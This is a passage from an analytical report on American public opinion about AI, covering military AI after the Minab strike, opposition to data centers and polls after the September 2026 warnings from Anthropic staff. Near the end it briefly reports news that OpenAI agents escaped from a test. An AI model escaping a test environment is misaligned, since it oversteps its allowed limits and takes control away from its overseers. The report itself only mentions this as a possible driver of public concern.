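Still, this is evidence that people's views of AI in general are linked to their views of its use in war. If the link is causal, general views probably shape views of military AI more than the reverse, because people encounter AI on their phones long before they think about it in war. Campaigners hope for the opposite effect, that news from a war will change how people see the AI on their phones. The survey neither supports nor rules out that effect.

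### Why seeing more risk did not mean less support

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted before the survey that they would be less willing to let armies use it. Two of the four questions about risk come close to AI safety, as they covered losing control over people's lives to AI and existential threats to humanity. The other two were about unemployment and the manipulation of voters.

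This result is easy to misread, because the model compares people who see equal benefits in AI. In real life, people who see more risk may also see less benefit. Leaving the other attitudes aside, the relationship between risk and support without this adjustment would be about

$$0.10 + 0.45 \times s$$

where $s$ is the change in perceived benefits that goes with one more point of perceived risk. If $s$ were −0.3, the result would be −0.035, so people who saw more risk would be slightly less supportive after all. The survey does not show that frightening people about AI would make them support AI weapons.

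Jungherr and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why no clear negative effect was found. People who find AI dangerous may want their own country to have it because other countries will. A high risk rating may also just mean that a person thinks AI is important, with large benefits and large dangers.

Their other results are some evidence against the explanation about dangerous rivals. If fear of other countries were driving support for military AI, people with little confidence in international rules should have supported it more. They supported it less, which was another failed prediction.

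Both surprising results could arise because some people choose high numbers whatever the question. They would report high benefits, high risks, high confidence in international rules and high support for military AI. The same habit might explain why people who objected on principle to lethal autonomy were slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses, but it can't explain why they were less favourable to the lethal ones. Still, the coefficients for risk and for confidence in international rules are both only 0.10, and a modest habit of this kind could produce them.

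Support for an AI weapon is a poor measure of concern about AI. A person could be very worried about AI and still want the army to have more of it. A pollster who asked only about support would count this person as unconcerned.

### What a rival's weapons do to support

Most Americans expect other countries to use AI against them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in AI. In the survey, 87% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, and 43% thought it very likely. Support for AI weapons rose to 53% if a rival was building them.

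That figure shows how people answer when a question mentions a rival, and news about a real weapon might have a larger or smaller effect. But it is consistent with research by DiGiuseppe and others, cited by Jungherr and colleagues, which links support for autonomous and AI weapons to perceived competition and the behaviour of adversaries.

Jungherr and colleagues found only weak signs of the same pattern. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were a little more favourable to military AI. The largest coefficient was about 0.05, so even moving from complete trust in Russia to complete distrust would add only 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. There was no clear difference by trust in Russia in the other five countries, or by trust in China in any country, even Taiwan.

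The gap may exist partly because Gallup named the threat in its question, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about trust and weapons separately and left respondents to connect them. People with a reason to want AI weapons may not think of it until somebody mentions it, much as Zaller and Feldman would predict. This matters for campaigns because anyone who warns about military AI will face opponents who bring up China.

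A warning about a rival's AI could therefore raise both concern about AI and support for building more of it. The demand for weapons might hurt a campaign for international limits more than the concern helps it.

### How opposition changed after the Iran war

The Ronald Reagan Institute, which promotes a strong American military, surveys the public on defence every year, so readers can compare opinion before and after the war. *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, reports that 32% of Americans opposed further integrating AI into military systems in November 2026, up from 24% in 2025.

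Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The earlier survey, the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), had 2,507 adult respondents in late October and early November 2025, and the later one had 2,508, so the margin of error for the change is about 2.5 points.

The Iran war might have caused the rise, since it made the military use of AI more visible and Minab gave people a reason to object. However, Americans also became more negative about many other things that year. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) describes a "dour mood" across the answers. Confidence in the military fell from 77% to 69%, support for sending weapons to Ukraine from 64% to 52%, and support for sending military equipment to Taiwan from 71% to 52%.

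Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, is the most useful comparison because it is also expensive new military technology but had no part in the school strike. Support for a large increase in its funding fell from 68% to 61%, almost as much as opposition to military AI rose. The same gloom about the president and the military could have caused both changes, even if what people learned about AI had little or no effect. Worry about AI outside the military could also have increased opposition to military AI, after a year that included highly publicized resignations and warnings from AI companies.

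A panel study could test some of these explanations against each other if it also asked people what they had heard about AI in the war. If that news caused the rise, opposition should have grown most among people who had heard it. If disapproval of the president caused the rise, opposition should have grown most among people who disapproved of him, whether or not they had heard anything about AI.

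Opposition to more AI in American forces rose despite concern about a rival. In the November 2026 survey, 76% of Americans were concerned about China's military use of AI, and 32% opposed more AI in American forces. Presumably many people held both views, and at least 8% of respondents must have, because the two shares add up to 108%.

### Whom people blame

People's opinion of a weapon doesn't show whom they will blame for its mistakes. Someone might think target-finding software saves lives overall and still blame the Pentagon for Minab. Another person might want the software banned but blame only the officers because, in their view, a program can't be guilty.

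Whether worry spreads from the strike to AI in general could nevertheless depend on what people blame. People who think "the AI bombed a school" have a direct reason to distrust other AI systems. People who blame a careless analyst have learned about the armed forces instead, and they may conclude that better AI would have prevented the strike, as Albergotti suggested. FrameWorks found that Americans often blame people rather than technology for harm involving AI. If they do the same in war, even a terrible strike could barely change their opinion of AI.

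In a survey, the Reagan Institute asked Americans whether various factors had reduced their confidence in the military. According to Daily Sabah, President Trump's performance as commander-in-chief was the only one that a majority (54%) said had done so. This is only weak evidence that people would blame political leaders for a bad strike, because the question was about confidence in the military as a whole and not about Minab.

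Scholars who worry about a "responsibility gap" note that when a complicated system of people and machines causes harm, it may be hard to find anyone to hold accountable. The public may find this easier than scholars do, because ordinary people can simply blame everyone involved. A survey question that makes people choose one culprit would hide this. It would be better to let respondents rate how much blame each party deserves, from the analyst and the commander to the company and the software.

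Correcting a false story may also change what readers blame. A reader who first hears that Claude chose the school, and later that an old database was at fault, might stop worrying about AI or decide that neither AI nor the military can be trusted.

An accident should reduce support most among people whose opinion depends on how well a weapon works. Research by Horowitz and Maxey, as Jungherr and colleagues summarize it, shows that some opposition to lethal autonomous weapons comes from moral conviction and some from doubts about their results. A mistake like Minab gives doubters a new reason to object, while people who oppose such weapons on principle would object anyway. But evidence that the next version makes fewer mistakes could win the doubters back, even if people supervise it no more closely.

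### Whether the war made people more worried about AI in general

National polls show no sign that the Iran war raised concern about AI as a whole. In June 2026, more than three months after the strike on the school, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was no higher than in August 2023.

This doesn't show that the war had no effect on the people who heard about it. Suppose that 8% of Americans had heard a lot about AI in the war by June, as in the September survey, and that it made an extra 20 in every 100 of them more concerned than excited. That would be a very large effect for one news story. Yet it would raise the national figure by only

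$$0.08 \times 20 = 1.6 \text{ points}$$

Pew could easily have missed the effect, because with samples of 5,000 people, the margin of error for a change between two polls is about 2 points. Pew also asked about AI in "daily life", and people who are horrified by AI in war might still like it there.

Other polls from that spring suggest that people judge AI mostly by what they encounter in their own lives. In its March poll, taken about a week after the strike, YouGov found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, while 16% expected mostly or entirely positive ones. Among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62% expected negative effects. Using AI may make people think better of it, or people who dislike it may avoid it, but either way their opinion is connected to whether they use it.

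Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 30, 2026) reports growing pessimism about AI's effects on daily life and education. The Americans polled were also concerned about its use in the military, at work and in politics. The war may have added to the pessimism, but it doesn't obviously explain why people would think AI harms education.

Most of Slingshot's respondents had already heard about Grok's sexualized images. A case that well known can influence national opinion even if it changes each person's view only slightly. Fewer people have so far heard stories about military AI, and those stories would have to reach far more people to change national opinion.

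### The experiment that would separate the effects

To find out whether a military case makes people more worried about AI, researchers would have to control who learns about it and then ask about AI that has nothing to do with war. The Minab strike would be a good subject, since most Americans know little about AI's role in it. Four randomly chosen groups could read different texts of about the same length:

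1. A report on an unrelated subject.
2. An account of the strike that mentions the outdated record and the deaths but not AI.
3. The same account, with an accurate description of how staff had relied on AI software to catch old data.
4. The same account, with the early suspicion that Claude had chosen the school, followed by the correction.

The comparison between the second and third groups matters most. Reading about dead children might make people gloomier about everything, including AI, so comparing the third group with people who read something unrelated could exaggerate the effect. Researchers could check for this by also asking about another technology, such as nuclear power. If worry about nuclear power rose just as much, reading about the strike would have affected people's mood more than their view of AI.

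Everyone should answer the general questions about AI first, then those on military AI and blame, so that questions about air strikes don't influence the general answers. The general questions should include how likely people think it is that humans will lose control of AI, and whether governments should require safety tests for civilian models. Pew's question about concern and excitement would be worth adding because its usual results are known.

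Such an experiment would have to be large. If the text about AI's role in Minab raised opposition to military AI by 9 percentage points, a spillover of about a third, as in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, would raise general concern by about 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points when about half the population is concerned, each group would need

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}360 \text{ people}$$

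Four groups would require more than 17,000 people, compared with 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. Researchers could use fewer people by measuring concern on a scale with many steps, or by asking the same people before and after they read, although asking beforehand might reveal the study's purpose.

A second survey some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts, but it would be hard to keep enough participants. Only about 26% returned for Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, and at that rate each group would have to start with nearly 17,000 people to keep 4,360. Paying people enough to return would probably be cheaper than recruiting so many.

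Researchers can sometimes use news events instead of an experiment. If a survey about AI happens to be under way when a strike is reported, they can compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after. Nobody is assigned a text to read, so the result reflects how much attention people actually pay to the story. But a war brings other news on the same day, which could also affect the answers. Any effect would also be diluted by people who never heard that AI was involved, which in the case of Iran was a large part of the country.

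## Whether opposition to data centers reflects or creates concern about AI

If any concrete case can make the public care about AI safety, data centers are a likely one. Most Americans now have an opinion about them, while few have followed the use of AI in the Iran war. Companies want to build data centers near people's homes, neighbors can hear them, and local governments can stop them.

People who oppose a data center may dislike what it would do to their town, and would object just as much to a noisy factory. They may already distrust AI or the companies behind it, and oppose the building because it is a part of AI they can do something about. Or they may start out worried about noise and come to worry about AI while fighting the data center. The data center has created concern about AI only in this last case. Different people may have different reasons, but surveys can test each explanation.

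| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Local costs | Opposition depends on what people expect the building to do to their area, and fair compensation reduces it |
| Existing distrust of AI | People who dislike AI oppose data centers wherever they live, and more so when a question mentions AI |
| Learning from a local fight | Concern about AI rises after a proposal, mostly among the people involved |

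### How fast opposition grew

The news site Heatmap has repeatedly asked registered voters about a data center near their home. In August 2025 they were evenly split, according to the blogger Andy Masley, but by May 2026, 71% were against and 21% in favor. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) puts opposition at three-quarters in August 2026, with more than six in ten strongly opposed.

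Opinions of how data centers affect the surrounding area have also worsened. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a Pew survey from January 2026 with one from July and August. The share of Americans who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, for home energy costs from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life nearby from 30% to 49%. Even on local tax revenue, one of the main benefits developers promise, the share rose from 12% to 21%. Because opinion worsened on every question, a general dislike of data centers may be influencing the specific answers.

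Not every poll finds that a majority opposes data centers. In May 2026, Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one. Heatmap found twice as much opposition in the same month. Different wording or samples could explain the gap, but most other polls from 2026 are closer to Heatmap's result.

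The word "AI" may be one such difference. Clark and Halsey (2026), of the California Institute of Technology, asked 2,000 registered voters in December 2025 about "AI data centers" in their area, and more than 60% were opposed. A month earlier, Harvard researchers, also using YouGov, asked 1,000 Americans about a data center and found them evenly split. Masley also cites a poll in which an "AI data center" was clearly less popular than a traditional one. Dislike of AI could explain this, but he points out that the new AI data centers are often far larger, so people could expect more local damage from them.

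### What opponents give as their reasons

When people explain their opposition in their own words, they mostly talk about resources. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) reports an open-ended question from April, in which half of opponents mentioned data centers' excessive use of resources. Masley adds up the answers about AI, which Gallup sorted into negative views of AI (14% of opponents) and specific concerns about it (13%). Some people may be in both groups, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI at all.

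About 70% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed a local data center, so roughly 10% to 19% of the public opposed one and gave a reason connected with AI. That is still a large group compared with the 6% of voters who named AI as one of their two top issues in The Argument's poll.

Opponents of data centers give different reasons when researchers suggest some. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June 2026 and found that 65% opposed a data center in their area. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". But when the researchers listed five factors, including the development of AI, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had influenced them. The list may have reminded some of them of a real concern about AI, while others may just have agreed to everything on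 it.

The Harvard survey gives the best evidence that people judge data centers as they would any other large project. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes how respondents rated four kinds of facility in their area. The researchers turned the ratings into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support):

| Facility | Score |
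|---|---|
| Large e-commerce warehouse | 0.61 |
| Automobile factory | 0.57 |
| Data center | 0.51 |
| Petrochemical facility | 0.37 |

Two-thirds of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices, and nearly as many thought it would create long-term jobs. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher prices. But people who expect higher prices often expect more pollution too, and comparing people who agreed about the other effects roughly halved the connection between expected prices and support. The expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other effect measured.

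"Quality of life" is a vague phrase, though. A person who strongly dislikes AI could easily say that a data center would make the town a worse place to live. None of the five effects in the survey concerned AI itself, so the result can't show that local worries matter more than worries about AI. The survey also dates from November 2025, before most of the rise in opposition.

### What the claims about water and power bills are worth

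Local costs may explain the opposition, but some of what people have heard about those costs is false. Masley traces the claim that data centers raised electricity bills by 267% to a wholesale price, which is what utilities pay for power, at one point on the grid near a nuclear plant in New York that had recently closed. CBS News and Senator Elizabeth Warren were among those who repeated the figure as a rise in household bills.

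A household bill also covers power lines, maintenance and much else, so it rises by less than the wholesale price. Suppose that wholesale power makes up a third of a bill. If its price doubles and the utility passes on the whole increase, the bill rises by

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 100\% \approx 33\%$$

Wholesale electricity prices have more than doubled in some areas with data centers, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). Bove adds that in most of the country, data centers have probably affected prices less than utilities' other investments and storm damage to the grid.

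Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, calculated that households in the state paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than in the previous year (Fortune, 2025). Data centers may not have caused all of that rise. A state law was supposed to make data centers pay most of the costs of serving them, but the group says ordinary customers still had to cover nearly 40% in the first filing under the law.

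Claims about water are harder to check, because water use depends on how a data center cools its computers. Some systems evaporate water and constantly need more, while others circulate the same water for years. The effect also depends on location, since an amount that is trivial nationally could strain a small town's only aquifer. In The New Republic's *Nobody Here Wants the Data Center*, Indiana resident Dan Caruso says that local officials signed agreements with Amazon not to reveal how much water its data center would use. Companies that keep such figures secret are partly responsible when people believe exaggerated ones.

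Some other harms get less attention. Data centers in Northern Virginia have thousands of diesel generators, each the size of a rail car. According to a local critic quoted in the Lincoln Institute's *Data Drain*, the generators are officially for emergency power, but operators may run them for 50 hours at a time when the grid is short of electricity. So opponents are wrong about the most famous number but not about everything. Someone could oppose a particular data center on good evidence without having a view on AI.

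### Whether opponents are really objecting to AI

Researchers at the University of Virginia think the dispute over data centers is about more than local costs. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes their experiment with 809 American adults. They randomly assigned each participant to judge only one facility within ten miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill.

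Participants liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred living near a nuclear plant to living near a data center. About 200 people judged each facility, so the shares opposed to any two facilities would have to differ by about 10 points to rule out chance. Participants also thought data center developers were the most likely of the four kinds of developer to break promises or harm the community to get ahead.

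The researchers conclude that people who judge a data center are judging the AI industry. But much of what they found supports a simpler explanation, that people see little local benefit in data centers. Participants expected data centers to bring their town fewer benefits than any other facility, and their willingness to accept a facility depended largely on such benefits. A third of those who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs unprompted, always favourably. Only 15% of those who judged a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those mentions were sceptical. Participants also thought that data centers would benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would, which would be surprising if they rejected AI altogether.

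The experiment can't isolate the effect of AI, because the four facilities differ in too many ways. A warehouse and a data center, for example, differ in jobs, power use, noise and what people know about them. A better test would keep the building's size, water use and number of jobs the same for everyone and vary only its purpose. Half the participants would read that it trains AI models and the other half that it stores hospital records. Any difference in opposition would then come from AI.

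In the University of Virginia's June survey, people who did not support a local data center named the one-off tax rebate that would make them support it. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million. Opponents who name a price seem to be concerned with how the data center would affect them personally. But people who fear AI might also take the money if they expect the company would otherwise build the same data center in the next county. Maura Austin, a behavioural scientist at the university, told WVTF that in a further experiment, direct payments raised support more than any other offer, but still not to an average level (*UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, 2026).

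### Living near one

Opponents with no data center nearby seem to contradict the local-cost explanation. Milltown's best-known result is that only 8% of opponents know of a data center near their home. Fortune misreported this in a headline as "only 8% of opponents actually live near one". According to Pew, about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, which means many people must live near one without knowing it.

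The 8% also means little without a comparison. Bove gives the same figure for Americans in general. If both numbers are right, opponents are as likely as everyone else to know of a data center nearby, which suggests that knowing of one has little effect on whether people oppose them, not that opposition comes from far away.

Pew's own analysis also found that people who live close to a data center have much the same views of the facilities as people who don't. But this comparison covers only existing data centers, 87% of which are in urban areas, where a windowless building may attract little notice. Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, where they can replace fields and woods. People may react more strongly to a proposed data center than to one they are used to.

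Milltown reports that attitudes to AI and big technology companies predicted opposition better than living nearby did (Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026)). If living nearby predicts almost nothing, even a weak predictor would do better. The more important comparison is between attitudes to AI and the local effects that people expect. Those expectations were widespread, with 67% of voters citing rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers. In addition, 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies.

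In a less publicized Milltown result, 49% supported a temporary halt to building new data centers, while 34% would oppose one near their home. This is harder to explain by local costs alone, since someone who objects only to having a data center nearby should be happy for it to go elsewhere. However, bills can rise across a whole region, so a person may have a financial reason to oppose a distant data center. A temporary halt may also have sounded like a mild request for more time.

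### Masley and the case against him

Masley makes the fullest case that the opposition is about data centers themselves. He is worried about advanced AI and would like to believe that millions of Americans had come to share his fear, but he thinks opponents mean what they say about water and power. He also admits that this conclusion suits him, because he has spent a lot of time correcting claims about data centers.

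He has three main arguments besides people's stated reasons. Americans view most of the companies building the largest data centers favourably, and only 8% strongly disapprove of Amazon. They also like Amazon's warehouses, which would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to punish the company. Finally, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, while opposition to data centers has risen sharply. He attributes the opposition to years of news stories about local damage, followed by a construction boom that brought data centers to many more towns.

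Another writer who fears advanced AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same polls, arguing that people distrust AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction, and that a data center combines all of them. In this account, people object first and cite water and noise afterwards. Coal plants kill people through air pollution, yet data centers have become less popular, so the writer reasons that the physical effects of data centers can't be the main objection. Developers who promise tax revenue, jobs or better cooling change few minds because people don't believe them. Ordinary people can also go to a meeting about a building, while they can do little about AI in general.

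The comparison with coal shows that opposition to data centers is out of proportion to the harm they do. It is weaker than it looks, because Masley thinks people have been misinformed about the harm and so would expect the same result. The same writer notes that power lines are about as unpopular as coal plants. Presumably few people oppose power lines because of their views on AI, so this result suggests a general dislike of construction.

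Promises have failed to change minds, and this is better evidence against Masley. He once cited a survey in which support seemed to jump by 31 points after voters learned that a data center would reuse its water. He withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that the figure was the share of people who had become more supportive, perhaps only slightly. Austin also thinks that quieter and more water-efficient data centers would not overcome the opposition. Still, people who don't trust a developer's promise about water may sincerely worry about water.

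Masley's point about timing doesn't settle much either. Someone who has disliked AI since 2023 but learned only this year that data centers run it could go from having no opinion of data centers to strongly opposing them, without disliking AI any more than before. The news coverage he blames has a similar timing problem, because many of his examples date from 2023 to 2025 and most of the swing came later.

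Age differences, however, are some evidence that opposition reflects concern about AI. Young adults are the most opposed to local data centers, and according to Masley they are also the group whose concern about AI has risen significantly. Water and electricity bills seem unlikely to bother young adults more than their parents, though young adults may care more about the environment.

Both writers doubt that fear of extinction or loss of control is a major cause of the opposition, and this is the point in their debate that matters most for AI safety. Even if dislike of AI explains most of the opposition, that dislike may have more to do with jobs or the wealth of technology companies.

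### One county's dispute

Prince William County, Virginia, had one of the country's biggest disputes over data centers. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, describes a plan for as many as 37 buildings on 1,700 acres at the edge of Manassas National Battlefield Park. The county changed its zoning rules to allow the project, and its board of supervisors defended the change in court for years before abandoning both the legal fight and the plan in 2026.

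The share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. Support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs also fell, from 61% to 37%. In Virginia's Loudoun County, Amazon has built data centers as close as 50 feet from houses.

It was mainly the companies that brought up AI, by insisting they had to build quickly to compete. Sylvia Whitt, a liberal retiree in Charlottesville, complained about water, electricity and environmental damage, and about other people making money at Virginians' expense. She thought the country should go on an "internet diet", so the technology she blamed was not specifically AI. Mark Lauzier, a conservative government worker from the Leesburg area, blamed money and greed. Neither lives in Prince William County, and two voters are not a representative sample of the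 state, but their complaints are close to what opponents tell pollsters.

Residents can know that a project is for AI and still object to it for other reasons. Caruso says the data center near him in Indiana went by two code names before people discovered that Amazon and Anthropic were behind it. He complains mostly about the secrecy and the water. When Merrillville, also in Indiana, paused data center development for a year, its council president said the town wanted to learn from the effects of a project next door (Fortune, 2026).

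Some protesters connect data centers with harm from AI. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* quotes Sharmin Hossain, who protested in Philadelphia in August 2026. She cited climate change, water and electricity prices, but also the surveillance that data centers make possible. Miquel Vila, who follows such disputes for the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Bove that opponents without a data center nearby see stopping construction as a way to stop AI. He may be right about the activists he follows, but they are probably much more interested in AI than the average opponent.

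Accounts like these can show what people said, but not whether the dispute changed their minds. Hossain may have opposed surveillance for years before she heard of data centers.

### Whether a local fight teaches people to worry about AI

The best available test comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked Americans about both subjects in two national surveys in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports the results:

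| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | about 68% | 68% |

The 12-point rise in opposition was the largest change on any question about AI. The other changes were small enough to be due to chance. If people who turned against data centers usually turned against AI as well, pessimism about AI should have risen, but it fell slightly.

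These figures put a rough limit on how much spillover there could have been. The second survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and if the first was similar, the margin for a change between them is about 5 points. Pessimism fell by 3 points, so a true rise of more than about 2 points is unlikely. If new opponents of data centers make up 12% of the population and nothing else influenced opinion of AI, then no more than about

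$$\frac{2}{12} \approx 17\%$$

of them can have become pessimistic about AI as a result. Most of those who turned against data centers did so without a matching change in their view of AI.

However, people who use AI often are less pessimistic about it, so increased use could have made some Americans more hopeful while data centers made others more worried. The question about regulation also misses some changes in concern, because someone who already thought the government was doing too little would give the same answer after becoming much more worried.

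As with news about AI in the Iran war, the national average could hide a large change among the few people most involved. Opposition rose across the country, mostly among people who had probably never been to a planning meeting. If 2% of Americans live somewhere with an active fight over a data center, and the fight makes a quarter of them pessimistic about AI, the national share of pessimists rises by only half a percentage point.

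A panel study that began before a data center was proposed could find such an effect. Annenberg seems to have interviewed at least some people twice, because it reports that their earlier use of AI did not predict their later opposition to data centers. It could therefore check whether people who came to oppose data centers also became more pessimistic about AI.

Annenberg's results on AI use are relevant to whether opponents of data centers already distrusted AI. Of people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. But opposition to local data centers was only slightly lower among frequent users (60%) than among non-users (64%).

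That looks like strong evidence against distrust of AI as a cause, but the survey was too small to provide it. Suppose that pessimists about AI are 30 points more likely than others to oppose a data center. Since the two groups differ by 25 points in pessimism, their opposition should differ by

$$0.25 \times 30 = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

The actual difference was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so distrust could have had no effect or a fairly large one.

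### The votes of November 2026

By August 2026, more than 530 American counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange. In the November elections, voters in many places could decide the issue directly. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) counts at least 38 jurisdictions that voted to limit or ban them. WVTF reports that nearly 40 states and localities did so, most of them apparently by large margins.

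A *Washington Post* article from the day after the election reported more than 20 successful measures. Late results probably explain part of the gap. Trackers may also disagree about what counts as a restriction, since a measure might ban data centers, pause construction or only tighten zoning rules. Estimates of blocked projects vary too. Cole estimates that opposition has blocked or stalled $68 billion worth of projects, while Data Center Watch puts the figure at $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone.

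These counts don't show why people voted as they did. A voter who fears losing control of AI and one kept awake by data center noise mark the same box, and ballots, unlike exit polls, don't record reasons. The places that held votes also weren't typical, because someone there had cared enough to get the question on the ballot.

The measures do create an opportunity to test whether local fights change what people think about AI. Researchers could compare places that voted with similar places that did not, using surveys from before and after the campaigns. If pessimism about AI had risen from 40% to 48% where people voted and from 40% to 42% elsewhere, the campaigns' effect would be roughly

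$$(48 - 40) - (42 - 40) = 6 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting the second change removes the influence of national news, which reached both groups. The estimate would still be wrong if the places that voted had already been turning against AI faster, so the researchers would need several earlier surveys to check that opinion had been changing at the same rate in both groups.

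## Whether concern becomes a priority, a vote or a demand

Few Americans have taken part in a fight over a data center, but in September 2026 a warning about AI itself reached most of the country within days. Early that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, said the chance of this happening within a decade was more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

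In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Far fewer had followed the use of AI in the Iran war. If events and insiders can raise public worry about AI, polls from that September should show an increase.

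### What Americans told pollsters in September

Between September 13 and 15, the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. Together these groups make up 63% of respondents, but the largest saw only a moderate risk.

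In the same week, most respondents to a CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Respondents could express this concern even if they thought such a threat was unlikely. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm autonomously.

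In a similar poll published by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in October, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

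These majorities are large, but pollsters had found similar ones years earlier. Reuters published *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* in May 2023. That summer, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement. Someone who saw only the September 2026 results could easily think Coxon and Amodei had caused opinions that many Americans already held.

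### Questions asked in the same words

Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos each asked at least one question in the same words before and after the September events. The table also includes two longer series, from Fox News and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The latest results in both series came out before the mid-September polls.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
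| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56% in 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |

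The March poll by Quinnipiac University had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is

$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell by 2 points, so a true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The warnings did not make many more people expect such harm.

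But Coxon was warning about extinction, and someone could come to fear that and still expect a chatbot to be useful next week. The question about human survival would be a much better test, but Quinnipiac did not report asking it in March. The published accounts of the Politico and AP-NORC polls don't include earlier answers to the same questions either. The 73% and 64% figures therefore show how people felt after the warnings, but not whether the warnings changed how they felt.

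The Reuters/Ipsos result rose 3 points in a month to its highest level since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, the margin of error for the change is about 3.8 points, so chance could explain the rise. The Straits Times writes that everyone who didn't call AI's impact positive or negative was unsure or gave no answer, which would be half the sample. This may be a mistake, because Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports very similar figures, 35% negative and 10% positive, and says that a majority thought AI's impact was mixed.

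YouGov did report a clear rise in concern in September. The title of its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a poll taken September 18 to 21, describes a faster change than Quinnipiac or Reuters/Ipsos found. But a rise that month could have causes besides the resignation. News of the OpenAI agents' escape from a test had come out over the summer, and by September candidates were campaigning against data centers.

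The clearest rise in pessimism came before September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI could make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup also found more people expecting job losses in 2026 than in 2025. Worry about work probably explains more of this rise than fear of extinction, although these polls can't prove it.

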